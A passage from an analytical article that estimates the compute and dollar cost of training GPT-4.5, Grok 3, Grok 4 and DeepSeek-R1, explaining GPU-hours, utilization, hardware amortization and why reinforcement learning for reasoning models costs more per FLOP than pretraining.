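The multiples are relative to Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. *Pre-training isn't dead* uses a slightly higher figure, so its tenfold increase appears here as 12. The last row's 76 percent of the 16-bit peak equals 38 percent of the 8-bit peak, which is an ordinary level of utilization for 8-bit training, though 76 percent would be implausible for 16-bit training.

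The forum estimate also shows why the cost of the run is better known than its compute. 100,000 H100s could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 90 days at a third of their 8-bit peak. That is 216 million GPU-hours, or about $460 million at $2.12 each. The compute is more than twice the 16-bit estimate, but the cost is only 17 percent higher, because OpenAI pays the same for an hour of chip time regardless of the number format or how much useful work the chip does.

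An error in the number of chips or the length of the run changes the cost and FLOP estimates by the same proportion. The only other input to the cost estimate is the price per GPU-hour, for which Epoch AI's range spans a factor of two. The FLOP estimate also depends on the utilization and the number format. For the same 185 million GPU-hours, 18 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, while 50 percent in 8-bit would give 6.6 × 10^26, more than five times as much.

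Utilization may well have been low. In standard training the chips must regularly stop and combine their results, so a single chip that runs 10 percent slow slows all the others. Patel and colleagues describe a training run at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which utilization fell from 40 to 30 percent as individual chips slowed down. Training across several clusters makes this coordination harder, and OpenAI's run had performance problems early on. If utilization averaged 25 percent in 16-bit arithmetic, the run used 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and still cost $390 million.

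### A second figure from Epoch AI

In September 2025, Epoch AI used a much lower figure for GPT-4.5. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) supposes, to illustrate how better post-training could make a smaller run worthwhile, that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. In a note to the example, Epoch AI puts the cost of Grok 4 at around $500 million and says it expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less.

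The two figures can't both be accurate, since $202 million is far below $500 million, not slightly below it. The $202 million is probably not a revised estimate, because Epoch AI gives no derivation for it and used a round number in the example to show pretraining costing 100 times as much as post-training. It is, however, just below the 80 percent range calculated above and close to the $180 million that the first Goodyear building alone would imply.

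The public evidence is too limited to support an estimate much more precise than "a few hundred million dollars." The estimates of $390 million for GPT-4.5 and $490 million for Grok 4 differ by only about 25 percent, which is too little to establish which run cost more.

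## Grok 3 and Grok 4: runs on a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in July 2023, makes Grok, the chatbot on his social network X. It released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July, and trained both at a site in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus. The number of chips is the best-known input for these two models because xAI advertised it, whereas for GPT-4.5 it is the hardest input to establish. The launch posts give no FLOP count, training time or cost, so outsiders know roughly how much hardware xAI had but have to infer how long that hardware ran for each model.

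### Colossus as it stood for each run

xAI built Colossus in two phases inside a former Electrolux factory. Fortune (2024) reported that the cluster came online over the Labor Day weekend, at the start of September 2024, with 100,000 H100s. Musk wrote that the work had taken 122 days. According to Buntz (2025), in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’*, a second phase doubled the count to 200,000 in another 92 days. xAI had trained its previous model, Grok 2, on just 8,000 GPUs.

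Sources differ on when the second phase ended. xAI's *Our gigafactory* gives February 2025, while SiliconANGLE (2025), citing xAI, says the GPU count passed 200,000 in May 2025. The February date is 276 days after xAI broke ground in May 2024, but the two building periods total only 214 days, so there was probably a gap of about two months between them.

The mix of chips is also uncertain. xAI lists 180,000 H100s in a single interconnected cluster. SemiAnalysis later counted roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s, plus about 30,000 Blackwell-generation GB200s. That matches the total of 230,000 that Musk gave in TweakTown's *Elon Musk*. H200s calculate at the same speed as H100s, so the split between them doesn't affect a count of H100-hours.

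Grok 3's pretraining ran mostly or entirely on the original 100,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reported Musk's announcement in early January 2025 that pretraining was complete. Even if xAI had started the cluster's second phase the day after finishing the first, the new chips would not all have been ready until December 2024. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes using the full 200,000-GPU cluster for Grok 4's reinforcement learning.

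### How much compute Grok 3 used

xAI described Grok 3's compute only by comparison with other models. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) puts it at "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models" without naming any of them. If xAI meant GPT-4, that would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If it meant GPT-4o, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, it would be 3.8 × 10^26. Musk compared Grok 3's pretraining with Grok 2 and also gave a factor of ten. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 is 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so his statement implies 3.0 × 10^26.

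Epoch AI's own figure for Grok 3 is higher, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 15 times its figure for Grok 2. Epoch AI cites training time, available hardware and statements from xAI and Musk. Buntz (2025), reporting on the launch in *Musk’s xAI launches Grok 3*, writes that Colossus was supposed to be ten times as powerful as xAI's previous supercomputer and that Musk thought 15 was closer. But a cluster 15 times as fast does 15 times as much computation only if the run lasts as long and utilization stays the same.

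In the same article, Buntz writes that Grok 3's training "reportedly" used about 200 million GPU-hours. Buntz credits a list of comparisons with other models to Wikipedia, but it is unclear where the 200 million figure originated. The figure fits the dates, because 100,000 H100s would have supplied that many GPU-hours in 83 days, and about 123 days passed between the cluster's opening and Musk's announcement. Running every chip for all 123 days would have supplied 295 million GPU-hours. The maximum could be somewhat higher, because some chips were probably running before September. Lockwood, citing Nvidia, says training began 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived.

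Combining the 200 million GPU-hours with the FLOP estimates gives the utilization that each would require:

| Estimate for Grok 3 | FLOP | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 42% | 21% |
| Epoch AI | 4.6 × 10^26 | 65% | 32% |

Llama 3.1 405B is a useful comparison because Meta disclosed much more about it than xAI did about Grok. Training took about 31 million H100-hours and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 34 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak. Epoch AI's estimate implies 65 percent, nearly twice Meta's rate, even though 100,000 chips are harder to keep busy than Meta's 16,000 or so. The estimate is therefore plausible if xAI did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, and probably too high if it didn't.

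Grok 3 almost certainly used more than 10^26 FLOP. With 200 million GPU-hours, it would have passed that level at a utilization of only 14 percent in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies it as the first model in its dataset with an estimate above 10^26. OpenAI may have passed that level earlier with GPT-4.5, which probably finished pretraining months before Grok 3 and used about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, as the hardware evidence suggests. But OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about a week after Grok 3 came out, and Epoch AI's list gives it a much lower figure based on benchmark scores.

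### What Grok 3 cost

At $2 per GPU-hour, 200 million GPU-hours cost $400 million. A reasonable low estimate is 120 million GPU-hours, enough for ten times Grok 2's compute in 8-bit arithmetic at 35 percent utilization. The high estimate is 295 million GPU-hours, the most Colossus could have supplied by early January. The prices below are the same ones used for GPT-4.5.

| | GPU-hours | Price per GPU-hour | Cost |
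|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs low | 120 million | $1.50 | $180 million |
| Geometric midpoints | 188 million | $2.12 | $400 million |
| Both inputs high | 295 million | $3.00 | $885 million |

Combining the inputs in the same way as for GPT-4.5 gives an 80 percent range of about $225 million to $705 million. This excludes some post-training, since xAI said on 19 February that Grok 3 was still in training.

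xAI owned its chips, so the amortized cost is the better guide. At the $1.37 per GPU-hour used for GPT-4.5, 200 million GPU-hours come to about $270 million. GPT-4.5 came to $250 million, so there is no telling which of the two runs cost more.

### Grok 4: $490 million by two methods

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to running all 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus cluster for 51 days. Epoch based the estimate on what it knew about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up.

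To estimate electricity use, Epoch AI starts with the maximum draw of the type of H100 it assumes, which is 700 watts. It multiplies this by 2.03 to include other computing equipment, such as network switches, and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. It then takes three-quarters of the result because average draw during training is below the peak. That gives 1.28 kilowatts per chip, or 315 gigawatt-hours over the whole run, close to the published 310.

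This may be slightly high. On the same assumptions, 200,000 chips would draw about 340 megawatts at their peak, while Buntz estimates 250 megawatts for the site and SemiAnalysis about 300, including the GB200s. The error would hardly affect the cost, because electricity is a small part of it.

Epoch AI then calculates the cost in two ways. For a rental cost, it multiplies the GPU-hours by a market price, which it estimates with 90 percent confidence at $1.90 to $2.20 per GPU-hour. That range gives a cost of $467 million to $541 million, and the published median is $490 million. Denain and Wu's wider price range of $1.50 to $3.00 would give $369 million to $738 million.

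To calculate an ownership cost, Epoch AI estimates how long the chips will keep their value, based on how fast newer hardware improves, and counts the share of their cost that corresponds to the time used for Grok 4. It then adds electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The low end is about the average industrial price in the United States, but Colossus seems to have relied mainly on mobile gas turbines, which may have cost more to run. At the geometric midpoint of about 13 cents, 310 gigawatt-hours cost $39 million.

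That leaves about $450 million for hardware. If each chip costs $48,000 with its share of servers and networking, as in the invented run, 200,000 chips cost $9.6 billion. Fifty-one days is 4.7 percent of three years, and that share of $9.6 billion is about $450 million. So a useful life of about three years reproduces Epoch AI's result. The median is again $490 million.

The agreement between the two methods says little about whether $490 million is right, because both start from the same 246 million GPU-hours. If Grok 4 really took half as many, both methods would give about $245 million and would still agree. What the comparison does test is whether $2 an hour is a reasonable price for an H100, and even that depends on the assumed life of the hardware:

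| Useful life of the hardware | Hardware | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $674 million | $39 million | $713 million |
| 3 years | $449 million | $39 million | $488 million |
| 4 years | $337 million | $39 million | $376 million |

The choice affects comparisons with older models. At the $1.37 per GPU-hour applied to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, Grok 4's amortized cost is about $340 million, between eight and nine times GPT-4's $40 million. Epoch AI's $490 million is also amortized, but comparing it with the $40 million would make the increase look more than twelvefold, partly because the two calculations write off hardware at different speeds.

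### The FLOP figure implies unusually high utilization

Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 at full 16-bit speed performs 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so 246 million H100-hours could yield at most 8.8 × 10^26. Reaching 5 × 10^26 would have required 57 percent utilization, compared with 34 percent for Llama 3.1 405B. When Epoch AI compared final runs with R&D spending, it assumed 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning.

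Reinforcement learning makes an average utilization of 57 percent even harder to believe, because it runs at lower utilization and pretraining would have to make up the difference. If 200 million of the GPU-hours went into pretraining and the other 46 million into reinforcement learning at 20 percent utilization, pretraining would have had to run at 66 percent. If the hours were split equally, pretraining would have had to run at 94 percent, which no developer achieves.

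Epoch AI's explanation of the estimate sets out the steps from GPU-hours to electricity and dollars, but not how it arrived at the FLOP figure. It traces both the FLOP and the GPU-hours largely to xAI's public statements, "which are often vague", and warns of significant uncertainty. There are three straightforward ways to make the numbers fit:

| Possible explanation | GPU-hours | FLOP | Utilization | Rental cost |
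|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI trained in 8-bit arithmetic | 246 million | 5 × 10^26 | 29% of 8-bit peak | $490 million |
| The FLOP figure is too high | 246 million | 3.1 × 10^26 | 35% of 16-bit peak | $490 million |
| The GPU-hours are too low | 401 million | 5 × 10^26 | 35% of 16-bit peak | $800 million |

Training in 8-bit would resolve the discrepancy without changing the cost. At the Grok 3 launch, Musk and his staff quoted a speed of up to 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, which is the H100's 8-bit peak for sparse arithmetic. But Nvidia also advertises that number, so their quoting it is weak evidence about the format xAI used in training.

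If the FLOP figure is too high, the cost again stays at $490 million. Only an undercount of GPU-hours would raise it. The capacity of Colossus doesn't rule out an undercount. If all 200,000 chips were running from early February, they could have supplied about 750 million GPU-hours by the launch of Grok 4 on 9 July.

### What xAI said about scaling up

The GPU-hours for Grok 4 depend on how much more training it had than Grok 3, which is unclear because several of xAI's statements mention a factor of ten but compare different things. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that the company said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. R&D World reports that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba made the comparison with rival models instead. Musk told the same audience that total training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and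 tenfold again from Grok 3 to Grok 4, which gave Grok 4 "100 times more training than Grok 2".

Musk's figure can't be right for total compute. A hundred times Grok 2's compute would be 3 × 10^27 FLOP. At 35 percent utilization, that would take 2.4 billion GPU-hours in 16-bit arithmetic or 1.2 billion in 8-bit. Colossus could have supplied about 1.1 billion between its opening and the launch of Grok 4, even if it had done nothing else. He probably multiplied a tenfold increase in pretraining by a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, though these are separate parts of the total compute.

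Palazzolo's version is more useful, but calculating a total from it requires knowing how much reinforcement learning Grok 3 had. The table is based on the assumptions that Grok 4's pretraining took 200 million GPU-hours, the same as Grok 3's reported total, and that xAI's factor of ten refers to chip time.

| Grok 3's reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Grok 4's reinforcement learning | Grok 4's total | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
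|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 million GPU-hours | 220 million | $440 million |
| 2.3% | 46 million | 246 million | $490 million |
| 10% | 200 million | 400 million | $800 million |

Reinforcement learning's share was typically 1 percent for language models before reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI. Grok 3's share was probably higher, since xAI described its reinforcement learning as unprecedented in scale. xAI's launch post for Grok 4 also implies the 10 percent row if "pretraining scale" means that reinforcement learning used as much chip time as pretraining. Epoch AI's figure of 246 million GPU-hours would then be well short of the true total.

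Alternatively, Grok 4 may have cost little more than Grok 3. xAI said in its launch post that new infrastructure and algorithms made training six times as compute-efficient. If it included that gain when it said compute had grown tenfold, chip time for reinforcement learning less than doubled. Every total in the table also scales with the figure of 200 million GPU-hours for Grok 3, so if pretraining that model took only 120 million, the totals would all be 40 percent lower.

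A reasonable central estimate for the cost of training Grok 4 is $490 million, but the cost could easily be $300 million or $800 million. On the amortized basis used for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the low and high figures become roughly $200 million and $550 million.

Adding the costs of Grok 3 and Grok 4 together may count the same pretraining twice. In its post on Grok 4, xAI credits Grok 3 with scaling up pretraining and describes only new reinforcement learning for Grok 4, so Grok 4 may have started from the same pretrained model. If so, the $490 million for Grok 4 includes pretraining that xAI had already paid for. Based on Epoch AI's number of GPU-hours, Grok 4 would then have added only about $90 million, bringing the total for both models to $490 million rather than $890 million.

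### What SpaceX's accounts disclose

xAI's finances became public in 2026, after SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it on 2 February and then filed to sell shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) restates the accounts for earlier years as if SpaceX had already owned xAI and X. Constellation Research's *SpaceX's IPO* takes from the filing that xAI spent $12.73 billion on capital investment in 2025 and made an operating loss of $6.35 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion.

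The capital spending includes work on Colossus 2, xAI's next site. Operating expenses are a better comparison for the cost of a run because they include the yearly depreciation of hardware. They came to about $9.6 billion in 2025, calculated as revenue plus the operating loss, and also cover staff, the running of X and computing for Grok's users. Grok 4 would account for 5 percent of that if it cost $490 million and 8 percent if it cost $800 million, or less if some of its pretraining took place in 2024. Both shares are believable, so the accounts don't narrow the range.

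The newsletter theinnovationattorney points out that the filing also gives no utilization rate for the gigawatt of computing that SpaceX had deployed, so readers can't use it to check how heavily the chips were used.

The filing discloses what one customer pays for computing at Colossus. Anthropic is paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. But the contract covers both Colossus and Colossus 2, as theinnovationattorney notes, so the payment can't be converted into a price per H100-hour without knowing how many chips Anthropic gets at each. It would also be a 2026 price, while the chips were used to train Grok 3 and Grok 4 in 2024 and 2025.

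## How reinforcement learning for reasoning adds to the bill

Much of the uncertainty about Grok 4's cost comes from its reinforcement learning (RL), which may have cost anywhere from $40 million to $400 million. For a model like GPT-4, this stage was too cheap to matter. It became significant with reasoning models, which work through problems at length in writing before they answer, and which OpenAI made popular with o1-preview in 2024. Developers train this ability by having a model attempt difficult problems repeatedly. A chip does much less arithmetic per hour in this stage than in pretraining, so outside estimates that treat the two stages alike can easily get the cost wrong by a factor of three.

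### The training loop

Pretraining uses existing text, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates the text it learns from. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the process in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the reasoning model of that name. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning alone to V3, a model it had already pretrained, to produce an experimental version called R1-Zero.

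In each training step, the model wrote 16 separate attempts at each of 32 questions in mathematics, coding and logic. An attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and DeepSeek doubled that limit late in the run. Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts.

Software then scored the attempts. For a math problem, it compared the final answer with the known one, and for a coding problem, it ran the program against tests. This scoring is cheap because ordinary processors can do it. Tasks such as translation have no answer key, so developers often have another language model grade the attempts, which also uses AI chips.

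The scores determine how the weights change. DeepSeek's method takes each attempt's score, subtracts the average for all attempts at the same question, and divides the result by their standard deviation. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The training software then adjusts the weights to make attempts with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If all 16 attempts get the same score, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even though the attempts cost just as much to generate.

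Models that use tools need an environment to use them in during training. xAI trained Grok 4 to run code and browse the web, so an attempt could pause while a program ran or a page loaded. The developer has to pay for the machines that run those programs and for any AI chips that sit idle during these pauses.

### Why writing attempts leaves chips idle

Generating the attempts takes about a quarter of the arithmetic but most of the chip time. By the rule of six, training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, while generating it takes only 2. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) assigned 64 of their 80 chips to generating attempts and 16 to updating the weights.

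If neither group of chips spent much time waiting for the other, each updating chip did about 12 times as much arithmetic per hour as each writing chip. If the updating chips ran at 30 percent utilization, the writing chips would have run at 2.5 percent and the whole cluster at 8 percent.

The main reason is that a model writes one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory. An H100 can fetch about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or 1.7 trillion 16-bit weights, and performs 2 FLOP with each. A chip working on a single attempt therefore reaches only about 0.3 percent of its peak speed. In pretraining, the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens.

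Generating many attempts at once helps because each fetch serves all of them. A hundred attempts would bring the chip to 34 percent of its peak if it had nothing else to fetch. But it also has to store and reread intermediate results for every earlier token of every attempt. When attempts run to tens of thousands of tokens, these results fill the chip's memory and limit how many attempts it can process at once.

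Attempts also finish at different times, so if the model has to complete a whole batch before the next update, most chips end up waiting for the few longest attempts. Khatri and colleagues compared this arrangement with PipelineRL, in which the chips writing attempts switch to the new weights mid-attempt instead of stopping for each update. The two reached similar final performance, but PipelineRL needed less compute to get there because it cut the idle time.

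### Equal FLOP at unequal cost

Cost per FLOP is inversely proportional to utilization. The hypothetical run of 10^26 FLOP cost $187 million at 30 percent utilization and would cost about $560 million at 10 percent. At those rates, a developer that split 2 × 10^26 FLOP equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning would spend about $750 million, three-quarters of it on reinforcement learning. If the developer split the money equally instead, reinforcement learning would get only a quarter of the FLOP.

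Utilization falls during reinforcement learning, but how low is uncertain. Denain and Wu give a range of 5 to 20 percent in the main text of their article and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix, which describes the simulation behind their results.

| Utilization | Position in Denain and Wu's ranges | Cost of 10^26 FLOP at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Top of the range in the text | $280 million |
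| 10% | Midpoint in the text, top in the appendix | $560 million |
| 5% | Bottom of the range in the text | $1.1 billion |
| 3.2% | Midpoint in the appendix | $1.8 billion |
| 1% | Bottom of the range in the appendix | $5.6 billion |

The geometric midpoints of the ranges in the text and the appendix differ by a factor of 3.2. This matters little for a model with little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning took 5 percent as many FLOP as pretraining, and pretraining ran at 23 percent utilization (the midpoint of Denain and Wu's range), switching from the text's range to the appendix's would raise the total cost by about a fifth. If the two stages took equal FLOP, the same switch would multiply the total cost by 2.5.

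Estimates based on GPU-hours avoid this problem, so they are much more reliable for reinforcement learning than estimates based on FLOP. The two kinds of estimate differ widely for DeepSeek's model.

### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

DeepSeek published itemized costs for R1. According to Denain and Wu, DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower connections between chips.

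| Item | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 spent turning V3 into R1 came on top of about $6 million for V3 itself, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Willison's *DeepSeek v3* quotes the exact figures for V3 as 2,788,000 GPU-hours and $5,576,000, so R1 added about 5 percent to the bill.

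Before DeepSeek released these numbers, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated the cost at around $1 million. The estimate is a good test of Route B for reinforcement learning because DeepSeek has since disclosed most of the inputs that Epoch AI had to guess.

Epoch AI assumed that each step of R1-Zero's training used 1,024 questions with 64 attempts at each, as in some of DeepSeek's earlier work, and warned that this assumption was its biggest source of uncertainty. Over 8,000 steps, with attempts averaging 4,000 tokens, the model would have generated about 2 trillion tokens, which implied 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming the same utilization as V3's pretraining, which Epoch AI put at 23 percent of the 8-bit peak, R1-Zero's training alone would have cost about $1 million.

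DeepSeek used 512 attempts per step, not 65,536. At the same average length, 10,400 steps come to about 21 billion tokens and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so Epoch AI's FLOP figure was about 100 times too high. Its cost estimate for that phase was only five times too high, because utilization was also far lower than Epoch AI assumed, which partly offset the first error. Over 101,000 GPU-hours, 6 × 10^21 FLOP is less than 2 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak, or about 4 percent if attempts averaged 10,000 tokens. Epoch AI had considered utilization of around 5 percent and dismissed it as unrealistic.

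Waiting for long attempts could explain most of this. DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 attempts at a time and then split them into 16 steps. That works out to 650 rounds in 198 hours, or about 18 minutes each. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek served R1 to customers at around 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an attempt of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. If every round included an attempt that reached the token limit, and the next round had to wait for it, those attempts would account for more than 140 of the 198 hours.

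R1-Zero thus supports the lower of Denain and Wu's two ranges, at least for DeepSeek's methods at the time. Better scheduling, such as PipelineRL, has probably raised utilization since then. Reinforcement learning's size as a share of pretraining also depends heavily on the unit. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's share at 3.75 percent, measured in GPU-hours. Measured in FLOP, it was about 0.2 percent.

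### How RL budgets grew

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after o1, it showed a chart on which o3 had ten times o1's training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the chart must show only the compute used for reinforcement learning, not total training compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but solved around a quarter of the problems on a hard mathematics exam, which a model with so little total training could not have done.

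OpenAI did not disclose either amount. Epoch AI's breakdown of the company's 2024 spending assumed that reinforcement learning for the whole series took 1 to 30 percent of the compute used for the base models, which it presumed were GPT-4o and its smaller version. Taking GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP as the base gives 3.8 × 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, most of it for o3. At 10 percent utilization, that would cost $2 million to $64 million. GPT-4o's pretraining would have cost about $71 million at 30 percent utilization, so at the top of the range, reinforcement learning would have cost nearly as much as pretraining while using less than a third of the FLOP.

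A remark by Dario Amodei points to the lower part of the range. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, he wrote that every company was spending little on the RL stage, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He also wrote that companies were working quickly to raise this spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. He may have been guessing about companies other than his own, and o3 had not yet been released.

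Open models released in 2025 show that good reasoning scores don't require a large reinforcement learning budget. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which scored about as well as R1 and o1, took 140,000 H100-hours of reinforcement learning, or $280,000 at $2 an hour. Meta used more than 200 times as many GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, the model Nvidia started from. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cost a few hundred dollars even at 10 percent utilization. Both models were first trained on reasoning written by other companies' models, which left them less to learn through trial and error.

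Academic projects work at a similar scale. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the costs of several, including DeepScaleR. Its developers reported that it took 3,800 hours on A100s (the generation before the H100) and cost about $4,500.

Grok 4 is at the other extreme, with reinforcement learning that xAI described as "at pretraining scale". If xAI meant equal FLOP, and if pretraining took 200 million GPU-hours and reinforcement learning ran at a third of its utilization, the reinforcement learning would have taken 600 million GPU-hours and cost $1.2 billion. Those hours would be hard to fit into the schedule, since they are four-fifths of what Colossus could have supplied between February 2025 and the launch in July. Equal chip time, or 200 million GPU-hours, is more plausible, but Epoch AI's estimate for the whole run leaves only 46 million GPU-hours for reinforcement learning.

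| Model | RL chip time (GPU-hours) | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Relative to pretraining, by chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | About 110 | About $200 | Under 0.03% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 | $280,000 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 | $294,000 | 5% |
| OpenAI's o-series | 1–32 million | $2–64 million | 3–90% |
| Grok 4 | 20–200 million | $40–400 million | 10–100% |

The developers reported the figures for R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra. The figures for Phi-4-reasoning and the o-series assume 10 percent utilization, and the range for Grok 4 depends on how much reinforcement learning Grok 3 had. Even so, the largest RL budgets clearly grew much faster than 3.5 times a year. Grok 4's, in July 2025, was at least 100 times that of R1, released in January. Part of that gap is a difference between companies, because OpenAI was probably already spending more than DeepSeek.

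### What controlled experiments show about further spending

Whether developers will keep raising these budgets depends on how much improvement the extra money buys. For pretraining, researchers have long had scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its training compute. Khatri and colleagues looked for an equivalent for reinforcement learning. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, which would cost about $1.5 million at the April 2026 index price of $3.68 per GPU-hour for the similar B200.

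The researchers behind ScaleRL, a recipe for reinforcement learning, worked mainly with an 8-billion-parameter model and math problems that software could check. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and, at regular intervals, had the model attempt each one 16 times and recorded the share of correct attempts. They first tested individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Then they combined the best choices into ScaleRL and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours.

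The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of correct attempts after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For ScaleRL, B was about 2 in the 16,000-hour runs. With that value, a run that has reached half of the possible gain gets to 80 percent of it by doubling its compute and to 94 percent by doubling again. After that, more compute on the same model and data raises R very little.

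The curve predicted results accurately within the tested range. When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run, it put the ceiling at 0.645, and performance levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the kind of formula used for pretraining, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem when fitted to the same data. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another.

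Some changes to the method moved the ceiling, while others only affected how quickly the model approached it. In the early tests, calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The starting method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the attempts exceeded the length limit. A developer that scales up the wrong method can therefore spend a great deal on a run that stalls or fails.

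Some of the changes that raised the performance ceiling also made training more expensive. Allowing 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to better final results. Larger batches had the same effect. A bigger base model uses more compute per token but can need less RL compute overall. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute.

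So a developer can't keep improving a model by running the same reinforcement learning for longer. It has to supply harder problems, longer attempts or a better base model. It is uncertain how far this applies to the largest models, because their training used far more compute. 100,000 GB200-hours correspond to roughly 250,000 H100-hours, and even the 46 million H100-hours that Epoch AI's estimate leaves for Grok 4 is nearly 200 times as much. The frontier runs also covered many kinds of task and added new problems during training, whereas the ceiling in the formula applies to a fixed set of data. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the evidence on RL scaling thin and adds that methods have probably become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3.

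### What happens when RL catches up with pretraining

A stage that starts at 1 percent of the budget can grow tenfold almost unnoticed. Suppose pretraining costs $187 million and stays there while spending on reinforcement learning rises:

| RL cost relative to pretraining | Total cost | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $189 million | |
| 10% | $206 million | 1.1 times |
| 100% | $374 million | 1.8 times |
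| 300% | $749 million | 2 times |
| 900% | $1.9 billion | 2.5 times |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds $17 million, and the next adds $168 million. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, tripling it doubles the total cost. Tripling it again multiplies the total by 2.5, and this factor approaches three as pretraining becomes a small part of the total.

This is why Epoch AI expected the rapid growth to end. It estimated in 2025 that if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would match the compute of the largest training runs by 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, which Epoch AI put at about four times a year. A further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from the point of equal cost would raise the total in the table from $374 million to about $2.1 billion.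 To do that within four months, a developer would need a cluster more than five times as large or would have to take chips from everything else.

Reinforcement learning matches pretraining in cost before it does in FLOP. If it runs at a third of pretraining's utilization, it costs as much as pretraining once it uses a third as many FLOP. At tenfold growth every four months, the costs become equal about two months before the FLOP do.

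If spending on reinforcement learning (RL) rises from 1 to 100 percent of pretraining cost, the total nearly doubles even without any growth in pretraining. With RL spending growing tenfold every four months, that rise takes eight months. The total would then be growing at a rate of 2.8 times a year, which lies between the two baseline rates. RL could therefore keep the cost of final runs on trend through a pause in pretraining growth, but only once. After that, total spending has to rise as quickly as RL spending does.

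### Costs that a FLOP count leaves out

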